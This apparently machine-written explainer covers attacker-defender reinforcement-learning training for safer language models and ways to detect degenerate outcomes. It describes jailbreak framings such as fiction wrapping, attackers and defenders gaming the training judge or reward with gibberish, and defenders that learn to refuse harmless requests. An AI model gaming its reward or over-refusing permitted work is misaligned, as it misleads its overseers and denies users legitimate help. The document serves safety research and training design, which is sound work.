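# Detecting degenerate outcomes while attacker and defender language models train against each other

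## How attacker-defender training works and how it goes wrong

Attacker-defender training is a way to make a language model, the defender, safer by having another model, the attacker, write attacks on it while it learns. Developers already train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as for help with a phishing scam. Users get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise the harmful request, for instance as fiction or research. The usual remedy has been to collect jailbreaks, train the model to resist them, and repeat this when new ones appear. In the newer method, the attacker writes the jailbreaks during training. Training both models in the same run, so that each adapts to the other, is called co-training.

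Attacker-defender training uses reinforcement learning. A model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training can end with the attacker repeating one trick or the defender refusing every request. If neither side can raise its reward by changing, the outcome is stable even though the defender is not both safe and useful, and it is called a degenerate equilibrium. To notice this in time, developers need to know what determines the rewards.

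### One training step

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a system in which one set of weights plays both attacker and defender, an arrangement called self-play.

Each training step starts from a seed prompt, a plain request that the attacker has to rewrite. The team drew 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half harmless, from the public collection WildJailbreak. The harmless seeds resemble the harmful ones in form. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one asks for a program that reads public government files. The model receives the seed with an attacker's instruction, reasons privately, and then writes the new prompt. It should make a harmful seed stealthier, or make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it innocent.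 The same model then takes the defender's turn. It receives the rewritten prompt with a defender's instruction, but not the seed or the attacker's reasoning. It again reasons privately and writes an answer.

The training judge is WildGuard, a separate classifier with seven billion parameters. It gives each exchange three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. A fixed formula turns the labels into one reward for the attacker and one for the defender.

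The algorithm then updates the weights. For each output, it subtracts from the reward a small penalty for drifting away from the original model's way of writing. It then subtracts the average for the same role and divides by the standard deviation. Attacks that did better than the average attack become more probable and worse ones less probable, and the same goes for answers. Liu and colleagues found it critical to average the two roles separately, since a single model has to learn from opposite rewards. In self-play, the attacker's and defender's updates add up to one change in the shared weights.

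Other systems use separate weights for the attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) updates both models in the same step. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) freezes the attacker for a number of steps while the defender learns, then freezes the defender while the attacker learns. Whether the two share weights affects how strong the attacks are, because with shared weights every improvement in the defender also changes the attacker.

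### What the rewards pay for

In Self-RedTeam, a harm term rewards the defender by a fixed amount for a harmless answer and penalizes it by the same amount for a harmful one. A refusal term rewards the defender for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and penalizes it for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both terms, so it gains by getting the defender to give a harmful answer or to refuse a harmless prompt.

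Two further reward terms are not part of the contest between attacker and defender. A format term rewards both roles for keeping private reasoning separate from public text. A faithfulness term rewards the attacker when the judge's label for the rewritten prompt, harmful or harmless, matches the seed's label. This loosely tests intent faithfulness, meaning whether the rewritten prompt still asks for what its seed asked for. A tax fraud seed rewritten as a shoplifting prompt would pass, because both are harmful.

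If the amounts of the harm and refusal terms are both 1, for illustration, the defender's reward from the contest is as follows.

| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's answer | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
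| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The table shows why the designers mix in harmless seeds. If every prompt were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum each time. With an equal mix, it earns 1 on average, against 2 for a perfect defender. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a defence policy that was trained only on adversarial prompts and learned to put a refusal in front of its output whatever the input. The protected model then declined a school arithmetic problem about children following an ice cream truck.

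Harmless seeds weaken the pull towards refusal but don't remove it. With the same illustrative amounts, a defender that answers every harmless prompt, gives harmful answers to a share *f* of the harmful ones and refuses the rest earns 2 − 2*f* on average. Refusing every prompt earns 1, which is more once *f* passes one half, so a weak defender facing a strong attacker can gain by doing that. Liu and colleagues also leave half of the seeds in each group unrewritten, so the defender sees equal shares of plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless requests.

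### What an equilibrium guarantees

Game theory calls the resting point of such a contest a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, two shops are in equilibrium if each has set its best price given the other's price. The definition requires only stability, so an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everyone.

Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of their game with a single payoff *r* between −1 and 1. The defender receives *r* and the attacker receives −*r*, so the game is zero-sum. An unsafe answer has *r* = −1 and a safe answer has *r* ≥ 0. A plain refusal has *r* = 0 because it is safe but of little use. Under these assumptions, they prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

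The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender at equilibrium gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's payoff at −1. The attacker already does as well as it can at equilibrium, so the equilibrium payoff would also have to be −1. But a defender that refused everything would get 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at equilibrium. The proof depends on the score of 0 for refusals, which lets the defender avoid a negative payoff on any prompt.

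The theorem has limits, some of which the paper states. It describes a property of the equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches it. It also leaves out the format and faithfulness terms, which the paper treats as constraints on the players, although the real rewards enforce them only approximately. Wen and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only in expectation. They prefer a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to each prompt separately. If a safe fallback is available on every prompt, such a defender has no chance of giving an unsafe answer.

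Neither result makes the defender useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the safe retreat in the proof can itself be an equilibrium. If the defender refuses every prompt, its payoff is always 0, so the attacker cannot gain by changing strategy. If the attacker sends only prompts to which every answer is either unsafe, with a payoff of −1, or safe, with a payoff of 0, the defender cannot do better than refuse. Together, these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

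The argument depends on that condition on the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues justify it by assuming that training starts from an attacker that already sends such prompts and keeps the attacker close to its starting point. They prove that moving a share δ of the attacker's probability to other prompts changes the payoff by at most 2δ. If 5% of the probability moved to prompts worth answering, the average gain from giving up blanket refusal would be at most 0.1, a weak incentive in a noisy training run.

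They place an ideal defender at the other extreme, one that answers each harmless prompt as helpfully as possible and each malicious one safely. The attacker does best against it by sending only malicious prompts, on which the highest payoff for a safe answer is 0. The payoff is then 0 for both the ideal defender and the blanket refuser, so it doesn't distinguish them. They differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends.

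This argument applies to the simplified game. Self-RedTeam's actual reward rules out an equilibrium in which the defender always refuses, because a quarter of the prompts are harmless requests that reach the defender unaltered, and refusing them lowers its reward. When La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam models of three sizes, the models still answered between 88.8% and 96.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous. The always-refuse equilibrium is therefore a poor prediction of how a run with a good mix of harmful and harmless prompts ends, but it does show that a stable run doesn't guarantee a useful defender.

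### The failures that signals must catch

Attack collapse is the narrowing of the attacker's output to a few patterns. *DACE* (2026) defines it formally using the entropy of the attacks' distribution over a fixed list of strategies, which measures how evenly the attacks spread over the list. The attacker has collapsed when this entropy, divided by its highest possible value, falls below a chosen threshold, with most attacks in a few dominant strategies. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its late attacks used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story. Their self-play attacker stayed more varied. But co-training does not reliably prevent collapse. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a tendency to collapse under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each output against others for the same input. A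 defender that has met only a few patterns may have no resistance to the rest.

Attacks can also become unreadable text that no user would write and that contains no request. La Malfa and colleagues had training runs degenerate into nonsense, typically a row of exclamation marks. Paulus and colleagues see a related danger in zero-sum rewards, where the attacker receives the negative of the defender's score. The attacker can then win by provoking gibberish from the defender, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection of a harmful request. They instead reward the attacker when the defender makes a specific mistake, either complying with a harmful seed or deflecting a harmless one.

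A fluent attack may not preserve the intent of its seed prompt. Turning a harmful seed harmless gives the defender an easy win, but turning a harmless seed harmful does more damage because it shifts the mix towards prompts where refusal is rewarded. In Liu and colleagues' attacker-only run, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's label fell to about 60%, even by the loose test used in their reward.

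Sometimes the attacker stalls or refuses to attack. It can stall because of the update rule. When all attacks in a batch fail equally, they earn the same reward, so comparing each reward with the average gives no direction for improvement. Refusal comes from earlier safety training. In Self-RedTeam runs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker refused to write 25.27% of 4,527 sampled attacks, while the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models never exceeded 0.11%. Wen and colleagues found that an untrained attacker was also reluctant, so they first trained it on worked examples of rewriting. A less obvious failure is for the attacker to write about the task instead of doing it. La Malfa and colleagues reproduce an analysis by GPT-5.4, which found that the smallest Self-RedTeam attacker sent advice on making a prompt more detailed instead of the prompt itself.

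The defender's most obvious failure is refusing everything. The benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defender declines, measures this. Milder forms are more common in published runs. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without the private reasoning, it learned to refuse many harmless prompts that looked like attacks. It answered 98.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts but only 52.8% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

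A defender can also give safe but useless answers without refusing. Self-RedTeam's reward doesn't measure answer quality, so a minimal answer to a harmless question gets the same reward as a full one. After plain self-play, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered rose from 95.6% to 97.1%. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with those of a strong reference model, fell from 36.91 to 20.99. When Liu and colleagues mixed in ordinary training on the original model's own good answers, the score was 38.09.

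Judge exploitation means raising the training judge's score without making the improvement that the score is meant to measure. The attacker can do this with prompts whose content doesn't match their label, and the defender can do it with answers that the judge mistakes for safe or helpful ones. Paulus and colleagues found a likely case when they replaced a judge that compares two answers with one that grades each answer alone. The reward curves looked better, though their heights are hard to compare because they came from different judges. On adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety test, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, so the defender trained with the new judge was clearly worse.

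The last failure is forgetting. As the attacker moves on to new attacks, the defender stops training against the old ones and may lose its resistance to them. *DACE* links forgetting to attack collapse. When the attacker concentrates on a few successful patterns, the defender adapts to those and becomes weaker against earlier ones. *DACE* tests for forgetting by replaying a fixed old attack against the current defender and measuring how often it succeeds.

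### Why the training attack success rate is ambiguous

Every run produces an attack success rate (ASR) without extra evaluation. ASR is the share of attacks that draw an unsafe answer, according to a named judge. During training, the attacks come from the current attacker and the verdicts from the training judge. ASR should fall in a healthy run, and Liu and colleagues saw it fall as their defender improved.

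Suppose the ASR falls from 40% to 3%. The defender may have become robust, so that 97% of genuine, varied attacks now fail. Or it may not have improved at all. If it still gives unsafe answers to 40% of genuine attacks, but only 7.5% of the attacker's output is genuine and the rest is nonsense, refusals or innocent questions, the ASR is 0.075 × 0.40 = 3%. The defender may also be refusing almost everything, with the 3% made up of occasional slips or misjudged answers. The ASR would not show that it refuses harmless requests too, because only unsafe answers count as successful attacks.

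The ASR also misses the other failures. After attack collapse, it measures resistance to only one or two tricks. It doesn't detect forgetting because the old attacks are no longer in the sample. If the defender has learned to exploit the judge, the ASR is unreliable because it is based on that judge's verdicts.

Using a fixed set of test attacks removes the problem of the weak attacker, but ASR can still rank defenders in the wrong order. Wen and colleagues compared their full method with a version that had no attacker and trained the defender on plain harmful prompts. The version without an attacker had a lower ASR on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts (12.7% against 19.8%), but it answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts written to look like attacks, while the full method answered 96.8%. Paulus and colleagues reported a more extreme case, in which GRPO training lowered a Llama defender's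 ASR on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 1.5% but also lowered its rate of answering the disguised harmless prompts from 98.8% to 45.6%.

A rising ASR is also hard to interpret, because an attacker can succeed more often while its successful attacks become less convincing. In *CHASE* (2026), which trained attacker and defender over three rounds, the attacker's raw ASR rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and then 0.76, while the average convincingness rating of its successful attacks fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5.

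### What a good signal needs

Any further measurement has to be fast enough to repeat during training. Liu and colleagues stopped their runs at 200 steps, after two to four hours, which leaves roughly 36 to 72 seconds a step, too little for full benchmarks. La Malfa and colleagues needed about as long to test a model on nine benchmarks with one processor as to train it with three, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Computing a statistic from text that the run has already generated takes far less time. Slower tests have to be limited to selected checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular steps.

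Frequent checking makes false alarms likely even when the error rate is low. If a signal is checked at every training step and goes off wrongly 1% of the time, it produces two false alarms on average over 200 steps, and the chance of at least one is 87% if the errors are independent. Developers who have stopped several healthy runs because of false alarms will start to ignore the signal.

The alarm must also come early. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the point where the failure is established. With a long lead time, developers can return to a sound checkpoint and change the seeds, the reward or the judge while most of the run's compute is still unused. Testing only the finished model saves no training, whereas a lead time of 50 steps in a 200-step run saves a quarter of it.

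## Perplexity and other checks that attacks are still real attacks

A falling ASR is a good sign only while the attacker still writes real attacks, which are readable prompts that ask for what their seed prompts asked for. The readability check that needs the least compute is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random characters.

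### Computing perplexity

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity combines the probabilities p₁ to p_N that the model gave to the N tokens that actually appear:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, and the fourth root of 1/0.01 gives a perplexity of about 3.2. This is about the same as if each token had been one of three equally likely options. If the last token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be about 30.

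A strange passage raises the perplexity of a long text less than that of a short one. Take an attack of 200 tokens in which the first 180 have a perplexity of 5 and the last 20 are random characters with a perplexity of 100,000. The whole attack has a perplexity of only 13.5, which looks normal. Developers can catch such passages by scoring short stretches of about 20 tokens and keeping the highest value.

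The scoring model should be a frozen reference, usually a copy of the model from before training. If the attacker scored its own text, the scoring would change as the attacker trained. An attacker that had learned to write the same odd string every time would give that string a probability close to 1, and therefore a perplexity close to 1.

Many runs already keep a frozen copy of the original model in memory, because the penalty for drifting away from that model requires its probability for every token. Computing the rewritten prompt's perplexity given the attacker's instruction and seed prompt therefore takes almost no extra compute. Scoring the rewritten prompt alone takes one more pass through the model, but it better tests whether a user might have written the text, since words copied from the seed no longer look predictable just because the seed is in the context.

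When the reference model sees the same instruction and seed as the attacker, the average log perplexity per token splits into two parts:

average ln(perplexity) = attacker's entropy + KL divergence from the reference

Entropy here measures how uncertain the attacker is about its next token. KL divergence measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. If perplexity and entropy rise together, the attacker's text is becoming more random. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports this happening when the attacker was rewarded for high entropy. With a maximum bonus of 0.1, entropy stayed moderate, but with 0.15 it rose sharply and the text became incoherent. If perplexity rises while entropy falls, the attacker has settled on something the original model would rarely have written, which could be an effective new attack or a meaningless phrase.

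### Percentiles, rises and falls

Each training step produces a batch of attacks, and averaging their perplexities can hide differences between them. If half the attacks score 5 and half score 500, the mean is 252.5 and the geometric mean is 50, and neither is close to any attack's actual score. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 5 and 500, which reveals both groups. If only 2% of attacks are gibberish, they show up only in the most extreme percentiles, so developers need to pool several steps to get a stable figure.

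A sharp rise in the upper percentiles of perplexity can mean that some attacks are gibberish. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trained an attacker in cycles and compared perplexity with a judge's score for each attack. In the first cycle, the outliers in prompt perplexity were degenerate prompts, such as strings of repeated newlines. Prompt perplexity predicted failure well only above 100, and some high-perplexity attacks still succeeded when the target's answer was fluent. The perplexity of the answers was more informative, because incoherent answers rarely counted as harmful. By the sixth cycle, the attacker had largely stopped provoking incoherent answers.

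High perplexity is therefore a reason to read the attacks, but it doesn't prove that they are useless. The threshold of 100 doesn't carry over to other runs, because perplexity depends on the scoring model. Developers can set their own threshold by scoring the seed prompts and human-written jailbreaks with the same model.

Perplexity can fall because the attacker is reusing stock phrases, which are easy to predict. Repetitive gibberish can also lower it. Suppose an attack consists of 100 exclamation marks, and the first five each have a probability of 0.001 while the rest each have 0.98, because the model has picked up the pattern. The perplexity is about 1.4, lower than that of almost any real sentence. An alarm therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

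Low perplexity is even less reliable when the attacker is rewarded for it. In *FLRT* (2024), an optimizer searching for low-perplexity attacks found one that scored 17.6 under Llama-2-7B but was nonsense to a human reader. Scoring with two or three models made such results much less likely, because a text that exploits one model's quirks seldom exploits the others'. A developer who rewards low perplexity should therefore also log perplexity under a second model that the reward doesn't use.

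Gibberish classifiers have a similar weakness. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used a public classifier to estimate the probability that the attacker's prompt was gibberish, and penalized the attacker by that probability. The attackers learned to satisfy this penalty easily. *GenBreak* (2025), which trains attacks on image generators, used the same classifier. After long training, its attacker began to overuse punctuation, which the classifier failed to flag, so the team had to add explicit rules about symbols.

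### Does higher perplexity mean new attacks?

Liu and colleagues interpret higher perplexity as a good sign. They report that attacks from Self-RedTeam had a perplexity of 24.74, compared with 8.62 for an attacker trained on a fixed defender, and conclude that self-play finds novel strategies. They measured perplexity with a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified not to refuse requests.

The paper's main text gives the lower figure, 8.62, for the attacker trained against a fixed defender, but a table in the appendix gives it for the untrained base model, which is also the model used to measure perplexity. If the appendix is right, 8.62 is the base model's perplexity on its own writing. The base model's KL divergence from itself is zero, so training that moves the attacker away from the base model tends to raise perplexity whether or not the attacks are any good. Self-play without the extra training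 on ordinary answers gave a perplexity of 20.00.

Strange wording can also raise perplexity when the attacker has no new strategy. In one printed sample, the attacker turns a seed question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia into one about which "cryptic prophecy" triggered the civil war. Few models would predict that phrase, but it introduces a false premise and doesn't show a new way to get past a defender.

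Interpreting the higher perplexity as novelty requires evidence that the least predictable attacks also work and keep their seeds' intent. Perplexity percentiles would show whether all attacks became less predictable or a minority became very odd. The same model's perplexity on human-written jailbreaks would show whether 24.74 is unusual.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o assign about 250 attacks from each method to 35 known tactics, and the self-play attacks covered more of the tactics. This supports the claim that the attacks are varied, but it can't show that any are new, because a classifier that must choose from a published list will put a new tactic under an old name. The perplexities also come from trained attackers rather than successive training steps, so they don't show how early in training perplexity would have changed.

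### When gibberish answers earn a reward

The defender can produce gibberish too, and Paulus and colleagues see a danger that zero-sum rewards could teach the attacker to provoke it. This danger follows from how their judge grades answers. For harmful seeds, the judge grades how well an answer deflects the request, for example by offering safe information on a related subject. It gives the lowest grades, 0 to 2 out of 10, both to answers that comply with the request and to unreadable ones. If the attacker received the negative of this grade, making the defender produce gibberish would earn about as much as a real jailbreak. The same trick would work on harmless seeds, and the defender would learn little about resisting real attacks.

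Swapping the rewards removes this incentive. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, the defender answers both, and the judge picks a winner. If the seed is harmful, the version whose answer complies more wins, and if it is harmless, the version whose answer deflects more wins. Gibberish gets neither kind of answer, so it loses to any readable version that leads the defender to make the intended mistake.

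Paulus and colleagues do not test this argument separately. Their ablations, which change one component at a time, vary the judge, the update rule and the attacker but keep the swapped rewards. Their comparison with Self-RedTeam changes several things at once, including whether the two roles share weights.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues the opposite, that a zero-sum reward stabilizes self-play and prevents degenerate solutions. The disagreement comes largely from what the judges measure. In that paper's system, the judge grades how seriously an answer violates a usage policy, from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance. A gibberish answer violates no policy, so it should get a low grade and earn the attacker nothing.

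Self-RedTeam lies between these cases. Suppose its judge labels a gibberish answer as neither harmful nor a refusal. With harm and refusal terms of 1, the attacker would get 0 for provoking gibberish on a harmful prompt, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for a harmful answer. An attacker that can't find a jailbreak would therefore gain from garbling the answer. On a harmless prompt it would gain nothing, because its reward would be the same as for a proper answer. Developers who use such a reward should log the perplexity of both the attacks and the defender's answers.

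### Intent faithfulness

Paulus and colleagues' instructions to the attacker contain a stricter test of intent faithfulness than Self-RedTeam's comparison of labels. If the seed is harmful, an answer to the rewritten prompt must also answer the seed, so a tax fraud seed rewritten as a shoplifting prompt would fail. If the seed is harmless, an answer to the seed must also answer the rewritten prompt, which stops the attacker from adding a harmful request to an innocent one.

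The faithfulness of about 60% in Liu and colleagues' attacker-only run is low, because with an equal mix of harmful and harmless seeds, an attacker that ignored them and always wrote harmful prompts would still score 50%. The overall score also doesn't show which kind of seed the attacker changed. An attacker could score 60% by staying faithful to 60% of each kind, which would keep the mix of attacks balanced. It could also score 60% by staying faithful to every harmful seed and only 20% of the harmless ones. Then 90% of the attacks would be harmful, and the defender would have much more reason to refuse. Developers should log faithfulness separately for harmful and harmless seeds.

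The run lost faithfulness even though Self-RedTeam's reward includes a bonus for it. When the bonus is added to the other terms, a large enough gain in those terms can make up for losing it. *CHASE* therefore multiplies a score for getting past the defender by a score for intent. An attack that scores 1 for getting past the defender and 0 for intent would receive 0.5 from an equal average but 0 from the product. *Learning to Attack and Defend* applies the same idea to the prompt. Its judge grades faithfulness *f*, compliance with the assigned strategy *c* and coherence *h* from 0 to 10, and the prompt reward is *f*(*c* + *h*)/200. If compliance and coherence both get 9, a faithfulness of 9 gives 0.81 and a faithfulness of 2 gives 0.18.

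Other systems use a yes-or-no gate. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) gives its attacker a semantic reward only if a judge finds that the core meaning and goal are unchanged. In Paulus and colleagues' system, an unfaithful prompt can never beat a faithful one, and the defender doesn't train on it. The share of faithful prompts therefore also measures how much of the data is usable. If each rewrite were independently faithful 60% of the time, the defender wouldn't train on 40% of the prompts, and the attacker would learn nothing from the 16% of seeds where both rewrites were unfaithful.

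*CHASE* has its judge compare the seed with the defender's answer, while the other systems compare it with the rewritten prompt. The *CHASE* score correlated well with human ratings (0.841 on 100 pairs), and it suits a reward for successful attacks. It is harder to use as a warning that attacks have drifted off topic, because it also falls when the defender learns to refuse. A score based on the rewritten prompt avoids this ambiguity, though the judge can still make mistakes.

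### Attackers that refuse

An attacker that refuses to write an attack still produces fluent text, often in stock phrases with low perplexity. Refusals therefore need a separate check. A classifier or a search for phrases such as "I cannot" can count them.

Liu and colleagues compared two Llama checkpoints from runs that used the same random seed for sampling prompts. At step 200, one attacker had begun to refuse, while the other completed every rewrite shown. The first attacker refused harmful seed prompts and also a harmless one, the question about the Khmer Rouge, saying that it could not give a historically inaccurate response. Comparing labels would miss this case, because the seed prompt and the refusal are both harmless.

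Llama-3.1-8B attackers refused 25.27% of the time, while Qwen attackers almost never did. The Llama figure pools three checkpoints from steps 100 to 200, so it doesn't show when the refusals began or whether one checkpoint produced most of them. The team saw the problem in fewer than 10% of checkpoints, which suggests that it is concentrated in a few. Counting refusals for every run at every step would answer both questions and show how much warning the signal gives.

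The late refusals did little measurable damage. The defender from the refusing checkpoint answered 80.8% of the harmless prompts written to look like attacks, against 84.4% for the other defender, and had a lower attack success rate on harmful prompts (26.2% against 33.2%). Both differences are small compared with the spread across eight checkpoints. Refusals that started early would probably do more damage, because the defender would spend most of the run without those attacks.

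Removing the model's refusals before training reduces the problem. This lowered the Llama attacker's refusal rate to 7.21% in Self-RedTeam, and Paulus and colleagues chose such a model as the attacker in their Llama runs. But a model that is willing to attack isn't necessarily good at it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Llama model with its refusals removed but no attack training succeeded on 14.1% of test objectives against GPT-4.1, while a trained Qwen2.5-7B attacker succeeded on 72.5%.

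Refusals can also begin in the attacker's private reasoning. The same study found that Qwen3.5-9B often recognized the task as adversarial and decided while reasoning to refuse it. The team added a reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the attack, which was near zero at first and improved after about ten steps. So a high refusal rate at the start can be temporary, but one that appears after many successful steps is a clearer reason to stop and investigate.

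### Format checks

Format checks use fixed rules to detect patterns a proper attack shouldn't contain. Liu and colleagues track how often the attacker fails to keep its private reasoning separate from its prompt. A failure can expose the attacker's plan to the defender or leave the defender with no usable prompt.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that, in training with several conversation turns, attackers commonly answer the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt. Such an answer may pass a perplexity check because it is fluent, and a faithfulness judge may accept it because it is on topic. The paper therefore sets the prompt reward to zero when code blocks, headings or numbered lists indicate such an answer. The separate reward for the defender's answer remains and has twice the weight, so the attacker may still gain from this behavior. Developers should therefore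 also log how often the rule applies.

The rule can miss an attacker that answers the request in plain paragraphs, without any of the markers. It can also flag a genuine attack that contains a list. One successful example in the paper lists five numbered features and asks the defender to expand them. Reading a sample of the flagged prompts would show whether they are mostly answers or genuine attacks.

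Simple text searches can catch other failures, such as commentary that the attacker adds to its attack. Before training, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker introduced one attack as "a crafted prompt for the Defender AI" and ended it by offering further adjustments. The trained attacker's example had no such commentary.

None of these checks detects repetition, because each scores one attack at a time and repetition is visible only when developers compare attacks with one another. The trained attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* presented almost every request as part of a thriller or crime novel. Such prompts can be readable and faithful, with no refusals or formatting errors, so perplexity would stay level or fall slightly and the other checks would show no problems.

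## Measuring the diversity of attacks

Developers can compare attacks by their wording, their meaning or their strategy, which is the trick an attack relies on. These comparisons can give different results, because an attacker can use an old trick with new wording.

### Wording

Self-BLEU measures how many phrases the attacks share. It reuses BLEU, a score that translation researchers developed to compare a machine's translation with human ones. For each attack, a program finds the share of its words that also appear in the other attacks (p₁), and then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄):

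BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b is below 1 if the attack is shorter than the texts it is compared with, and 1 otherwise. Self-BLEU is the average of this score over all attacks, so a high value means the attacks repeat each other a lot.

Distinct-2 is simpler, and a high value means little repetition:

Distinct-2 = number of different word pairs / total number of word pairs

The prompt "Write a thriller about a hacker" shares five of its six words with "Write a thriller about a banker", along with four of its five word pairs, three of its four runs of three words and two of its three runs of four. The product of these fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76. The second prompt gets the same score, so Self-BLEU is 0.76. The two prompts contain ten word pairs, six of them distinct, so Distinct-2 is 0.6.

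If the second prompt is instead "Compose crime fiction featuring an intruder", the two prompts have no words in common. Self-BLEU falls to 0 and Distinct-2 rises to 1, even though both prompts use the same trick.

Both scores require only counting, so developers can compute them for every batch. They show when an attacker repeats its own phrases, but a good score doesn't show that its tricks vary. Gibberish also scores well because random strings share no phrases, so developers should remove attacks that fail the readability and faithfulness checks before measuring diversity, and log how many they removed.

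### Meaning

To compare meanings, developers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* measures this:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of two attacks is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. The usual summary is the average over all pairs of attacks. Some papers report 1 minus the similarity, so that a higher number means more diversity.

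Embeddings are useful for detecting an attacker that drifts towards one subject. Liu and colleagues mapped the embeddings of attacks written from 1,000 different seed prompts. Late in the attacker-only run, the attacks formed a few tight clusters, and many of them asked for a disinformation campaign whatever the seed was about. The self-play attacks stayed spread out and were 17.8% more diverse by embedding similarity.

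An attacker that keeps to the subject of each seed but always uses the same framing is harder to catch. If one seed is about tax fraud and another about poison, the two attacks will have fairly different embeddings even if both are framed as scenes from a thriller. *Learning to Attack and Defend* avoids this problem by generating eight attacks for each test objective and comparing only attacks on the same objective, so the remaining differences are in framing and detail.

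The average similarity can also be low when many attacks are near copies of each other. Suppose 30% of the attacks form a cluster in which every pair has a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. Only about 9% of the pairs lie inside the cluster, so the average is 0.17 and the set looks diverse. The share of attacks with at least one near copy, however, would be 30%.

### Strategy

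Measuring strategy requires a fixed list of tactics and a classifier, often a language model, that assigns each attack to one of them. If the list has K tactics and a share p_i of the attacks uses tactic i, three numbers describe the result:

coverage = number of tactics used at least once / K

entropy H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

effective number of tactics = e^H

Entropy is 0 if all attacks use one tactic and reaches its maximum, ln K, if they use all K tactics equally. The effective number is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits, and the effective number is then 2^H.

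Suppose that 91 of 100 attacks use one tactic, and nine other tactics appear once each. On a list of ten tactics, coverage is 100%. The entropy is

H = −0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.50

and the effective number of tactics is 1.65. Coverage misses the collapse because it gives a tactic used once the same credit as one used 91 times. Entropy catches it, although the nine single attacks contribute more than four-fifths of the total. Developers should also log the share of the most common tactic, here 91%, because rare tactics hardly affect it.

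Low entropy at a single step can be healthy, because an attacker that has found a weakness should exploit it until the defender has learned to resist. If the attacker switches to a new tactic every ten steps, the effective number of tactics is 1 at each step but 10 over a hundred steps. Developers can distinguish this pattern from collapse by computing entropy over single steps and longer windows, and by recording which tactic dominates. The attacker is stuck if one tactic keeps dominating after it has stopped working.

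### Collapse in published runs

Attackers tend to repeat themselves because of how developers reward them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. When a reward scores each exchange separately, it depends on success but not variety, so an attacker can repeat a question that works without lowering its reward. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues addressed this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by giving the attacker specific goals and adding a diversity signal based on embeddings.

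When the defender stayed fixed, Liu and colleagues' attacker mostly repeated one tactic, according to GPT-4o's tactic labels. In this attacker-only run, 86.3% of the late attacks used storytelling, and the entropy of the labels was 0.90 bits, or 1.9 effective tactics. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of attacks, and the entropy was 2.20 bits, or 4.6 effective tactics. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because with 248 attacks the 86.3% is accurate to about four percentage points.

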